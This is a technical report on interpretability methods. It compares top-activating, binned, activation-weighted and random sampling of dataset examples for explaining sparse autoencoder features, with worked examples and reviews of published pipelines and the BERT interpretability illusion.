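# Choosing dataset examples that explain a learned feature: top-activating, binned and random samples compared

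## Background: features, activations and explanations from examples

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can understand. These parts are called features (or latents in some papers), and a large autoencoder has millions of them. Features come without labels, so to find out what one stands for, a researcher collects snippets of text on which it is active, and a person or another language model reads them and writes a short description of what they have in common. Reading every snippet is rarely practical, so the researcher chooses a sample. The description can be quite different depending on whether the sample contains the snippets with the strongest activations, snippets from the whole range of strengths, or snippets picked at random.

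### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, the vector **x**. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a very small model with a single layer of 512 neurons, so **x** has 512 entries. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion such vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096 features. One of those features responds to text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. This report uses that feature as its example from here on because it is simple.

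The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns **x** into one number per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + b_i\big)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, which measures how strongly the feature responds at this token. The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the feature's learned weights, one for each entry of $\mathbf{x}$. The vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a learned offset that the encoder first subtracts from $\mathbf{x}$, and $b_i$ is the feature's learned bias, a single number. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the product of weights and input is 7.3 at some token and the bias is −2.1, the activation is 5.2. If the product at another token is only 1.5, the sum is −0.6 and the activation is zero. A negative bias therefore works as a threshold that the product must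 exceed for the feature to activate.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $m$ is the number of features, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned vector of length one, the direction of feature $i$. A feature with zero activation adds nothing to the sum. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following quantity small, on average over the training vectors:

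$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using many features at once increases the penalty, so training drives nearly all activations to exactly zero, which is what "sparse" means here. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active at a given token. Designs vary. For instance, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use the same weights for the encoder and decoder.

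### Why not simply describe the neurons?

Early work described neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and no short description fits all of these. When Bricken and colleagues looked through each neuron's 20 strongest examples, they found only one neuron with an example in Arabic script. Of that neuron's other nineteen examples, eighteen were in English and one was in Cyrillic.

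The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction (a particular combination of neurons) and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts occur at the same time. If the hypothesis is right, a method that looks for a large set of rarely active directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, might recover the concepts.

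Superposition may not be the only reason neurons have several meanings, because a neuron can acquire them even without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose single neuron is either on or off. The model sees four equally common kinds of context, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on for the first kind only, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training for next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The autoencoder instead trains on squared reconstruction error, which need not create this pressure.

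The autoencoder's loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It has no term for meaning, so one meaning per feature is only a hoped-for by-product. There is decent evidence that this happens. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers on *Towards Monosemanticity*, scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons on a scale that runs to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. However, this is one person's judgement of a very small model, and the team suspected that some of the features' weak activations were polysemantic, which a reader who sees only strong examples would miss.

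### From a corpus to a sentence

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. The autoencoder performs the first step. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline for the other two. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran it on autoencoders for two mid-sized open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their procedure is a good guide to how description and validation work in practice.

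They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the language model and its autoencoder, 256 tokens at a time, and collected the feature activations. With 131,000 features, that makes 1.3 trillion activations, but only about 50 features are active per token, so about 500 million activations are nonzero.

The next step is to choose snippets. A snippet is an activating context for a feature if the feature has a nonzero activation on at least one of its tokens, and an inactive context if the activation is zero on all of them. Paulo and colleagues took 40 activating contexts per feature, each 32 tokens long. There are several ways to draw these 40, and each needs an exact rule.

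Next, the pipeline marks the active tokens in each snippet with double angle brackets and lists their activations underneath. For the Arabic-script feature, most of the 40 snippets would show runs of Arabic text, much of it bracketed. The brackets would have gaps because the model's vocabulary splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically responds only to the second.

The explainer then reads the marked snippets and writes the explanation, a short description of what makes the feature active. The explainer can be a person, but at this scale it is a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B. It is instructed to describe concisely what the examples share and not to list alternatives, and it may ignore uninformative examples. So if 35 snippets contain Arabic and five contain something odd, the explanation will probably be "text in Arabic script", with no mention of what the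 other five contain.

Last, a scorer, usually also a language model, receives the explanation and new snippets, and predicts where the feature is active using only the explanation. There are several such tests, and they can give different results. "Text in Arabic script" would score well if the scorer only has to say which snippets activate the feature, but worse if it has to identify the exact tokens. This is because the feature is inactive on some occurrences of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a second Arabic feature is active instead.

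A bad score is hard to interpret because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, either the description or the decomposition may need work. The feature may be too muddled to have a short description, or it may be clear but poorly represented by the 40 snippets the explainer saw.

### How activations spread between weak and strong

A typical feature has an activation of zero on nearly every token in a corpus. According to Bricken and colleagues, features are usually active (have a nonzero activation) on between one in a million and one in a thousand tokens. The Arabic-script feature is at the high end of this range. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the feature can be active on at most 0.16% of all tokens (0.13 / 0.81).

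A feature's activation distribution is the spread of its nonzero activations from weak to strong. Usually, most activations are close to zero, with a long tail of strong ones. What the feature responds to often changes with activation strength. For example, only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic-script feature are in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that activate it above 5.

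The usual picture does not fit every feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes informally that activation distributions often have several peaks, especially in a model's early layers. The Arabic-script feature also looks like a partial exception. If 81% of all its active tokens are Arabic, but only 25% of those at the bottom of its activation range are, then the bottom can hold at most about a quarter of its active tokens, because a larger share would pull the overall figure below 81%. Some of the remaining 19% may not be errors, since the test for Arabic script counts shared punctuation as non-Arabic.

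### Forty snippets out of thousands

For many features, the explainer can read only a small share of the activating contexts. The 131,000-feature autoencoders in the study by Paulo and colleagues have between 30 and 66 features active per token on average, depending on the layer. Over 10 million tokens, the average feature is therefore active on 2,300 to 5,000 tokens. Several of these tokens can be in the same snippet, so the number of activating contexts is somewhat lower, but it is still in the thousands for many features. Features also vary widely in how often they are active. About 30% of the features in one of these autoencoders were active no more than 200 times in the corpus, and 15% were never active. If a feature has only thirty activating contexts, the explainer can read them all.

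One way to cover more of a feature's activations is to show the explainer more examples. *Towards Monosemanticity* used 49 per feature, some of them inactive. Paulo and colleagues tried 10, 20, 40 and 60, and scored the explanations by asking a language model whether the marked tokens in new snippets fit the description. Guessing gets about half right on this test. Median accuracy was 0.73, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75 respectively, so the gain from more examples is small and seems to stop at about 40, at least for the explainer they used. Showing 3,800 snippets of 32 tokens would require the explainer to read about 120,000 tokens per feature, compared with 1,280 for 40 snippets, and each layer has 131,000 features.

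Suppose a feature has 3,800 activating contexts whose strengths fall off exponentially, so that weak activations are common and strong ones are rare. The 40 strongest contexts, about 1% of the total, would all lie in roughly the upper half of the activation range, while nearly 60% of the contexts would lie in the lowest tenth. These top 40 would barely overlap with a random sample of 40. If the feature's subject matter shifts with strength, as it does for Arabic script, two explainers given the two samples could describe different things and both be right about what they saw.

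The better description depends on what the explanation is for. One that covers only the strongest activations, where the feature's subject is usually clearest, may be enough for someone who wants to name a feature or recognise it in another model. A monitoring system that raises an alarm whenever a feature is active at all needs a description that covers every activation, because most of its alarms will come from weak ones.

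An explanation might instead be meant to cover the cases that matter most to the model. A strong activation has a larger effect on the model's output than a weak one. Bricken and colleagues make a strong case for this in a one-layer model, but acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive for deeper models. Strong activations are also rare, so one has to weigh effect against frequency. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measures a feature's importance by its average squared activation, which approximates how much the feature contributes to the reconstruction. By this measure, the 40 strongest contexts of the invented feature account for about 17% of the total, and the weak majority in the lowest tenth of the activation range accounts for about 6%. The remaining 77% comes from contexts in between. The 40 strongest examples include none of these contexts, while a random draw of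 40 would include about sixteen of them.

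## The sampling rules defined exactly

"Top examples", "quantile sampling" and "random examples" can each refer to several procedures. A sampling rule is exact once it specifies the probability that each activating context enters the sample, which statisticians call the inclusion probability.

Suppose a feature has $N$ activating contexts and the explainer will read $k$ of them. A context's strength is usually the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. Number the contexts from strongest to weakest, and let $a_j$ be the strength of context $j$ and $\pi_j$ its inclusion probability, the probability that the sampling rule selects it. If a rule always selects exactly $k$ different contexts, the $N$ inclusion probabilities add up to $k$, so making strong contexts more likely to be selected makes weak ones less likely.

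### Five rules

A top-k sample takes the $k$ strongest contexts and leaves nothing to chance:

$$\pi_j = 1 \ \text{ if } j \le k, \qquad \pi_j = 0 \ \text{ if } j > k$$

A random nonzero sample ignores strength and gives every activating context the same chance:

$$\pi_j = \frac{k}{N}$$

The two binned rules divide the contexts into $B$ bins by strength and draw $k/B$ contexts at random from each bin. They differ in where the boundaries lie. Equal-count bins (deciles, if there are ten) each hold $N/B$ contexts. Equal-width bins each cover the same length of the activation range between zero and $a_1$, and hold however many contexts happen to fall there. In both cases, a context that shares its bin with others, $n$ contexts in all, has the inclusion probability

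$$\pi_j = \frac{k/B}{n}$$

unless the bin holds fewer than $k/B$ contexts, in which case all of them enter.

An activation-weighted sample draws contexts one at a time, with probability proportional to strength. As long as $k$ is small compared with $N$,

$$\pi_j \approx k \cdot \frac{a_j}{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}$$

so a context with twice the strength has twice the chance. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen and colleagues, combines draws of this kind with top examples.

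### Two meanings of "random"

A random nonzero sample contains only activating contexts. A random corpus sample is drawn from the whole corpus, whether or not the feature is active, so for most features almost all of its contexts are inactive. For example, if a feature has 10,000 activating contexts in a corpus of 10 million tokens, cut into 32-token snippets, then 3.2% of the 312,500 snippets are activating, and a random corpus sample of 40 would include about one. An explainer could learn very little from such a sample. Random corpus samples are useful mainly for testing whether an explanation wrongly predicts activity in ordinary text.

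Papers use "random" both for samples drawn from a feature's nonzero activations and for samples drawn from the whole corpus. Paulo and colleagues use it in the first sense when they compare random sampling with other ways of choosing the explainer's examples. The ten "random" sequences in *SAEBench*'s test set are random in the second sense. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which applies the benchmark, describes them as 21-token windows whose centres are drawn uniformly from the corpus. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the same protocol but calls them non-activating examples. The two descriptions are practically equivalent for a sufficiently rare feature, but if a feature is active on one token in a thousand and its active tokens are scattered through the corpus, about one in five sets of ten such windows would include at least one activating window.

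### Why deciles and random draws are nearly the same rule

Equal-count bins hold $N/B$ contexts each, so the inclusion probability of every context is

$$\pi_j = \frac{k/B}{N/B} = \frac{k}{N}$$

The number of bins cancels, leaving the same probability as for a random nonzero sample. Drawing four contexts from each decile therefore favours neither strong nor weak contexts. Any count or average over the sample, such as the number of snippets in Arabic script, has the same expected value under both rules.

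The rules do differ in variance. A random sample of 40 contains four contexts from the top decile on average, but the number can easily be two or seven, and about 1.5% of samples contain none. A decile sample always contains four. Protecting the explainer from an unlucky draw may matter for a single feature, but over hundreds of features, unlucky draws should mostly average out. Paulo and colleagues indeed found very similar score distributions for the two rules.

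The equivalence holds only if the bins cover all activating contexts, each bin supplies the same number of examples, and the draws within each bin are random. A program that takes the strongest contexts in each decile, or computes deciles over only the 1,000 strongest contexts, follows a different rule even if its documentation uses the same name.

### A worked example

In an idealised example, a feature has 10,000 activating contexts whose strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about $10{,}000\,e^{-t}$ contexts are stronger than $t$. This count falls to one at about $t = 9.2$, which we take as the maximum. Only about 100 contexts, or 1%, are stronger than half the maximum, 4.6. The explainer reads 40 contexts.

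| Rule | Expected number above half the maximum | Expected number in the lowest tenth of the range | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 40 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Ten equal-width bins | about 20 | 4 | about 4.4 |
| Activation-weighted | about 2 | about 9 | 2 |
| Ten equal-count bins (deciles) | 0.4 | 24 | 1 |
| Random nonzero | 0.4 | 24 | 1 |

The top-k sample covers very little of the feature's total activation, meaning the sum of all 10,000 strengths. The 20 strongest contexts all have strengths above 6.2 but account for only about 1.4% of this total. Extending the sample to 40 contexts lowers the cutoff to 5.5 and raises the share to 2.6%.

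A decile sample can lack strong examples even though it is spread over ten bins, because the top decile starts at 2.3, a quarter of the maximum. That bin covers three-quarters of the activation range, and nine in ten of its contexts are below half the maximum. About two in three decile samples contain no context above half the maximum, almost the same proportion as for random samples. The average strength does vary less between decile samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 compared with 0.16 for random samples.

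Activation weighting has a smaller effect than one might expect. A context of strength 8 is eight times as likely to enter the sample as a context of strength 1, but contexts near strength 8 are about 1,100 times rarer. The strongest context has a less than 4% chance of entering. Someone who measures importance by squared activation, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does, could weight the draws by squared strength. That would raise the expected number of sampled contexts with strength above half the maximum to between six and seven.

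Equal-width bins compensate almost completely for the rarity of high activations. The lowest bin holds about 6,000 contexts, each with a 1 in 1,500 chance of being sampled. Each higher bin holds about 2.5 times fewer contexts than the one below it, so the chance rises by the same factor. The rule calls for four contexts per bin, but the top bin holds only two or three. The sample includes all of them and falls slightly short of 40, and the number above half the maximum is actually 18 or 19.

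### Equal spacing in an image model

A small comparison in image models shows the difference between the two kinds of spacing. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They searched for directions in a layer's activity along which some visual property changes, such as the spacing of vertical edges. To see what a direction meant, they chose 32 points along it and generated a picture for each.

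They tried two ways of choosing the points. One spaced them equally between the lowest and highest observed values. The other placed them so that the same proportion of the observed activations lay between each point and the next. Equal spacing gave the more informative pictures, because most activations were zero or near zero and equal proportions oversampled that region. For the invented text feature, if 32 points were placed at equal proportions, including both ends of the range, 19 would fall in the lowest tenth of the range, and the two highest would be at 3.4 and 9.2.

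This is modest evidence for equal-width bins. Dey and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and had no measure of interpretability. Their directions can also run from negative to positive values, with the layer's average activity near zero, so the values don't crowd at the weak end of the range as they would for a sparse autoencoder feature. They also generated a picture for each point, so they could fill sparsely populated parts of the range as easily as crowded ones, while a researcher choosing text from a corpus can only use the contexts that exist.

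### Rules that researchers use in practice

Published procedures often combine rules. In a post of July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, compared several ways of choosing the explainer's examples for features of GPT-2, an older language model:

- the top 10, 20 or 40 examples
- 20 or 40 examples drawn at random from the top 200
- 10, 20 or 40 examples drawn at random from all activating examples
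- 20 examples from the top 200 together with 20 from all activating examples

In the worked example, drawing 40 contexts from the top 200 gives each of those 200 a 20% chance of selection and excludes all others. About 20 of the 40 would lie above half the maximum, as with equal-width bins, but none would lie below 3.9, where 98% of the contexts are. The half-and-half mixture gives each top-200 context about a 10% chance and any other context a 0.2% chance. It would supply the explainer with about ten contexts above half the maximum and about twelve from the lowest tenth of the range.

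Because the number 200 is fixed, the effect of these rules also depends on how often a feature is active. If a feature has only 200 activating contexts, drawing from the top 200 is the same as taking a random nonzero sample. If it has 100,000, the sample comes from the strongest 0.2%.

*SAEBench* relies more heavily on strong examples. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the procedure first takes the twelve highest non-overlapping peaks. It then removes every activation at least as high as the lowest of these peaks and makes seven activation-weighted draws from the rest. The explainer receives ten of the top windows and five of the weighted ones, and the others go into the test set. For the invented feature, about ten of the explainer's fifteen windows would lie above half the maximum, nearly all of them top windows.

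Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for this work, selects examples in two steps, which the user configures separately. According to *Automated Interpretability*, the library's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a constructor builds snippets from the stored activations, and a sampler then divides them into one set for writing explanations and another for testing them. The sampler can only choose among the snippets the constructor has built, so a context's probability of inclusion depends on the constructor as well as the sampling rule.

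Paulo and colleagues used the library to compare three options for the explainer: top examples, random examples and examples from quantiles. An early version sets the explainer's sample and the test sample separately. Its example configuration selects "quantiles" for the explainer, with 40 examples, ten quantiles and snippets of 32 tokens, and "even" for the test. That version also uses "random" for the inactive contexts shown to the scorer, which is easy to confuse with random draws among activating contexts. The code on the PyPI page uses "not active" for these contexts instead. The scripts for the published experiments are in a separate branch of the code, and newer versions may require different usage, according to the PyPI page. Reproducing a sample therefore requires the version as well as the settings.

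### Ranking and drawing by token or by context

The formulas above treat a context as the unit, but a program may use tokens instead. In a top-k sample, the main effect is repetition. If a passage of Arabic has ten strongly active tokens, a list of the strongest tokens could include all ten, each with nearly the same surrounding text. Ranking contexts by their maximum activation counts the passage only once.

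Whether random examples are drawn by token or by context can change what most of the sample shows. For the Arabic-script feature, 81% of active tokens are in Arabic script. Suppose, for illustration, that each Arabic context contains nine active tokens and every other activating context contains one. Out of 100 active tokens, 81 would then be in nine Arabic contexts and 19 in nineteen others. A draw by token would produce Arabic 81% of the time, but a draw by context would produce it only 32% of the time (9 of 28). Either method could reasonably be called random nonzero sampling, but the second would give an explainer much more reason to mention something other than Arabic.

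Activation-weighted draws have the same issue. *SAEBench* draws a token position and takes the text around it, so a passage's chance of being chosen depends on the sum of its activations rather than on its highest one. Passages with long runs of active tokens are therefore more likely to be chosen.

A ranking can also use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between a direction and the language model's activity vector and ignores the vector's length. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) rank text this way in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, where they search for text that matches a given direction, whether or not it comes from an autoencoder. An autoencoder's activation normally grows with the vector's length, so the two measures can put different examples at the top.

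### Duplicates

Web text contains many copies of the same notices, menus and licences. This affects top-k samples most, because identical text produces identical activations. If the strongest text occurs 40 times in the corpus, the explainer may read 40 copies of one example and describe that example. A random nonzero sample of 40 from 10,000 contexts would contain 0.16 of those copies on average.

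Overlapping windows create duplicates even when the corpus has none. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use 64-token windows that start every 32 tokens, so most tokens fall in two windows, and one strong token could take two places in a ranking unless the program drops one. *SAEBench* avoids this by requiring that its top peaks do not overlap. Removing repeated text before sampling also changes the random rules, because every distinct text then has the same chance of being chosen, however common it is in the corpus. This is a drawback if the explanation is meant to cover the activations that will occur in a monitoring system, since common text will cause many of them.

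### Snippet length and centring

Context length affects which contexts can be sampled. Cutting the corpus into pieces of 256 tokens instead of 32 merges every eight contexts into one and keeps only the highest activation strength among them. A weak activation in the same piece as a strong one no longer counts as a weak context, so even a random sample of nonzero contexts contains stronger examples on average, although the feature has not changed.

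The length of text that the language model is given at a time is a separate setting. When Paulo and colleagues increased it from 256 tokens to 1,024 (the length used to train the autoencoder), the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 5%. No sampling rule can find examples for a feature that never activates because the model was given too little text. The length of the snippets shown to the explainer had little effect on scores in their tests, but they expected 32 tokens to be too few for features that depend on longer passages.

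A program can cut snippets on a fixed grid or centre them on an active token. Paulo and colleagues let the active token fall anywhere in a 32-token snippet. The language models in these studies process text from left to right, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it. If active tokens are equally likely at every position, 31% of them have fewer than ten tokens of earlier text in the snippet, which may leave out the text that caused the activation. *SAEBench* centres its windows with ten tokens on each side of the active token. This guarantees some earlier text, but the ten later tokens cannot have influenced the activation.

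### Marking weak activations

A weak example is useful only if the explainer can see where the feature is active. *SAEBench* brackets a token only if its activation exceeds 1% of the highest activation in the top windows. For the invented feature, the threshold would be 0.09, and about 9% of a random nonzero sample would have no marked token. Fewer than 1% of activation-weighted draws would fall below the threshold. EleutherAI instead describes an optional threshold relative to each example's maximum, so the strongest token is always marked.

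### Bins and features with too few contexts

Equal-width bins are sensitive to the strongest context, because it sets the width of every bin. If the corpus contained one more context for the invented feature, with a strength of 20, the bins would become 2 units wide. The four bins between 10 and 18 would be empty, the top bin would hold only the new context, and the bin from 8 to 10 would hold about three contexts. Four draws per bin would yield about 20 contexts instead of 40. Equal-count bins would hardly change, because they depend on rank.

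When a bin has too few contexts, a program can show a smaller sample, merge the sparse bins, or fill the gap with extra draws from elsewhere. Drawing from the lowest bins, where most contexts are, makes the sample's activations weaker overall. Taking the strongest remaining contexts moves the sample towards top-k. Repeating the few contexts in a sparse bin keeps the intended proportions but gives the explainer no new information. A paper that reports only "ten equal-width bins" omits this rule, which can affect half the sample for a feature with a long tail.

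Rarely active features cause a similar difficulty under any rule. If every context that activates such a feature goes to the explainer, none remain for the test. *SAEBench*'s procedure can run out of examples sooner, because its weighted draws need activations not already used in its top examples. *Beyond a Bag of Features* excludes a feature from the evaluation if no activation above one millionth remains after the top positions are removed. The average score then covers only features active often enough to fill both parts of the sample.

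## Top-activating examples and their dependence on the corpus

Most published methods for explaining neurons and features show the explainer only the top-activating examples, as Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights*. This is done for good reasons, but these examples depend heavily on the corpus they come from.

### Why researchers start with the strongest examples

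Tokens that strongly activate a feature usually match its subject. In a random sample of 40 tokens that activate the Arabic-script feature above 5, about one would not be in Arabic script, compared with about 30 in a random sample of 40 from the bottom of its activation range.

A few examples are enough for the explainer when nearly all of them show the same thing. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, showing more than five to ten top samples adds little to the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how pipeline choices affect explanation scores, uses the ten highest-activating sentences per feature, partly to limit computation.

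Strong activations also have the largest effect on the decoder's output at a given token. Each feature's direction has length one, so the feature moves the reconstruction by a distance equal to its activation. In the worked example, the feature moves the reconstruction 6.5 times as far at the strongest token of a typical top-40 context as at the strongest token of an average activating context. But weak activations are far more common.

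Finally, top-k samples take little memory to collect, because a program only has to keep a running list of the strongest contexts for each feature. For 131,000 features and 40 contexts each, that is about 5 million snippets. A program that samples from the whole range may first have to store hundreds of millions of nonzero activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think that sampling from the whole range gives a more faithful picture of a feature, but acknowledge that it needs a lot of memory.

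### Explaining GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this practice in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which built on this work, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model, or 3.8 million tokens in total. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and wrote a short description of the neuron.

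Sources differ on these numbers. David Atkinson and Sheridan Feucht's (2024) class notes on automated interpretability give 50,000 examples and the top 20. The length of the prompts suggests five excerpts rather than 20. Lee and colleagues ran OpenAI's code and found that the list format takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. Twenty excerpts would therefore need about 5,100 tokens, but the prompts they measured averaged 2,338, including the worked examples showing GPT-4 what to do.

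Atkinson and Feucht also report that Bills and colleagues got better explanations from highly activating excerpts than from random ones. This finding is weak evidence about random nonzero samples for sparse features, because a GPT-2 neuron is rarely at exactly zero. A set of random excerpts is therefore closer to a random corpus sample, and the neuron may barely respond to many of them. OpenAI published data that allow a finer comparison. For each neuron, they include the top excerpts, random samples from several quantiles and a completely random sample, according to the project's documentation as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

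OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons, but only just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. According to the announcement, such a score means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, which is a narrower claim than accounting for its behaviour in general. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit of these explanations, found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

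The format of the examples can matter, as well as which ones are chosen. Lee and colleagues replaced the list of tokens and activations with the plain text followed by the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt to 959 tokens. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but did not change significantly with GPT-4. A study that compares sampling rules should therefore use the same format for all of them, especially if the explainer is weak.

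### Drawing from the top thousand

A later variant of top-k shows the explainer 15 examples drawn uniformly at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues call it MaxAct\* and credit it to Bruno Puri and colleagues.

MaxAct\* mainly reduces the influence of repeated texts and outliers. Forty copies of the strongest text would fill a plain top-15 sample but supply only 0.6 of MaxAct\*'s 15 examples on average. MaxAct\* also includes weaker activations. For the invented feature, the top 1,000 contexts are the top decile, so only one or two of the 15 examples would lie above half the maximum. The 9,000 weaker contexts still cannot be selected.

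Because MaxAct\* always uses the top 1,000 contexts, how far down the activation range it goes depends on the size of the corpus, as with the rules that draw from the top 200. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a corpus of 2.3 billion tokens for MaxAct\*. If the invented feature has 10,000 activating contexts in 10 million tokens, it would have about 2.3 million in this corpus, and the top 1,000 would all be stronger than ln 2,300, or about 7.7. Only about four contexts in the 10-million-token corpus are that strong, so MaxAct\* on the large corpus would select more extreme examples than a plain top-40 sample on the small one.

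The average strength of a random nonzero sample, by contrast, stays at 1 however large the corpus is. For top-k sampling, a larger corpus provides examples of rare features but moves the sample further into the tail for common ones. A real feature's tail may end sooner than an exponential one, which would limit this shift.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared descriptions of transcoder features generated from a large corpus with those generated from a corpus of 24 million tokens. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activity. The large corpus gave the best results overall, though the small one was competitive and sometimes beat simpler methods that used the large one. However, the researchers took the strongest examples from the large corpus and sampled the whole activation range in the small one, so the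 results can't separate the effect of corpus size from that of the sampling rule.

### One BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

A clear pattern in the top examples may come from the corpus as much as from the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, based on their search for meaningful neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. In a dataset of Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia-based dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. In a dataset of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had only one of these datasets would have found a convincing explanation and had no reason to doubt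 it.

The team then tested how common this was across four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from the Wikipedia-based dataset, 203,736 from a random part of Wikipedia and 198,085 from online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. For comparison, the team also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of all 768 neurons.

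Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
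| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns were therefore real properties of the top sentences, but they often changed with the dataset. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, though this average may rest on few neurons because the published counts include only five to eight neuron sets per dataset. It is at least as troubling that the top sentences for random directions, which nobody trained to mean anything, looked just as meaningful as those for neurons.

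### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. A neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region in each dataset. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the strongest sentence in one dataset activated the neuron less than the tenth strongest in the other. Comparing activation values across datasets would have exposed some of the misleading patterns.

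BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten top sentences may be neighbours that share a topic unrelated to the neuron. To test this, the team compared the distances among top sentences with the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The distributions overlapped more for sets of top sentences with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for sets without one (0.010). This supports the idea, but both overlaps are small, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level in two of the four datasets.

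Some of the patterns may reflect the annotators' imagination. Individual annotators noted between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set on average.

Unusual sentences made the top lists less varied but don't explain the illusion. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top activations, and one question about a rap lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But removing the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

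BERT's neurons did have some stable associations with words. The team divided each dataset into five equal-count bins by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from bin to bin. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four datasets, 1.9% of pairs showed one, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance if the datasets were independent. The evidence for these associations came from the whole activation range, so a reader of the ten top sentences could easily have missed them.

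### Does the illusion affect sparse features?

Misleading top examples are less of a risk for sparse features than for BERT's neurons. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, usually between −1 and 1, so every dataset has ten top sentences for it, even if the dataset contains nothing that the neuron specifically represents. A sparse feature is zero on most text. If a corpus lacks its subject, the feature may never activate, and the researcher gets no explanation instead of a misleading one.

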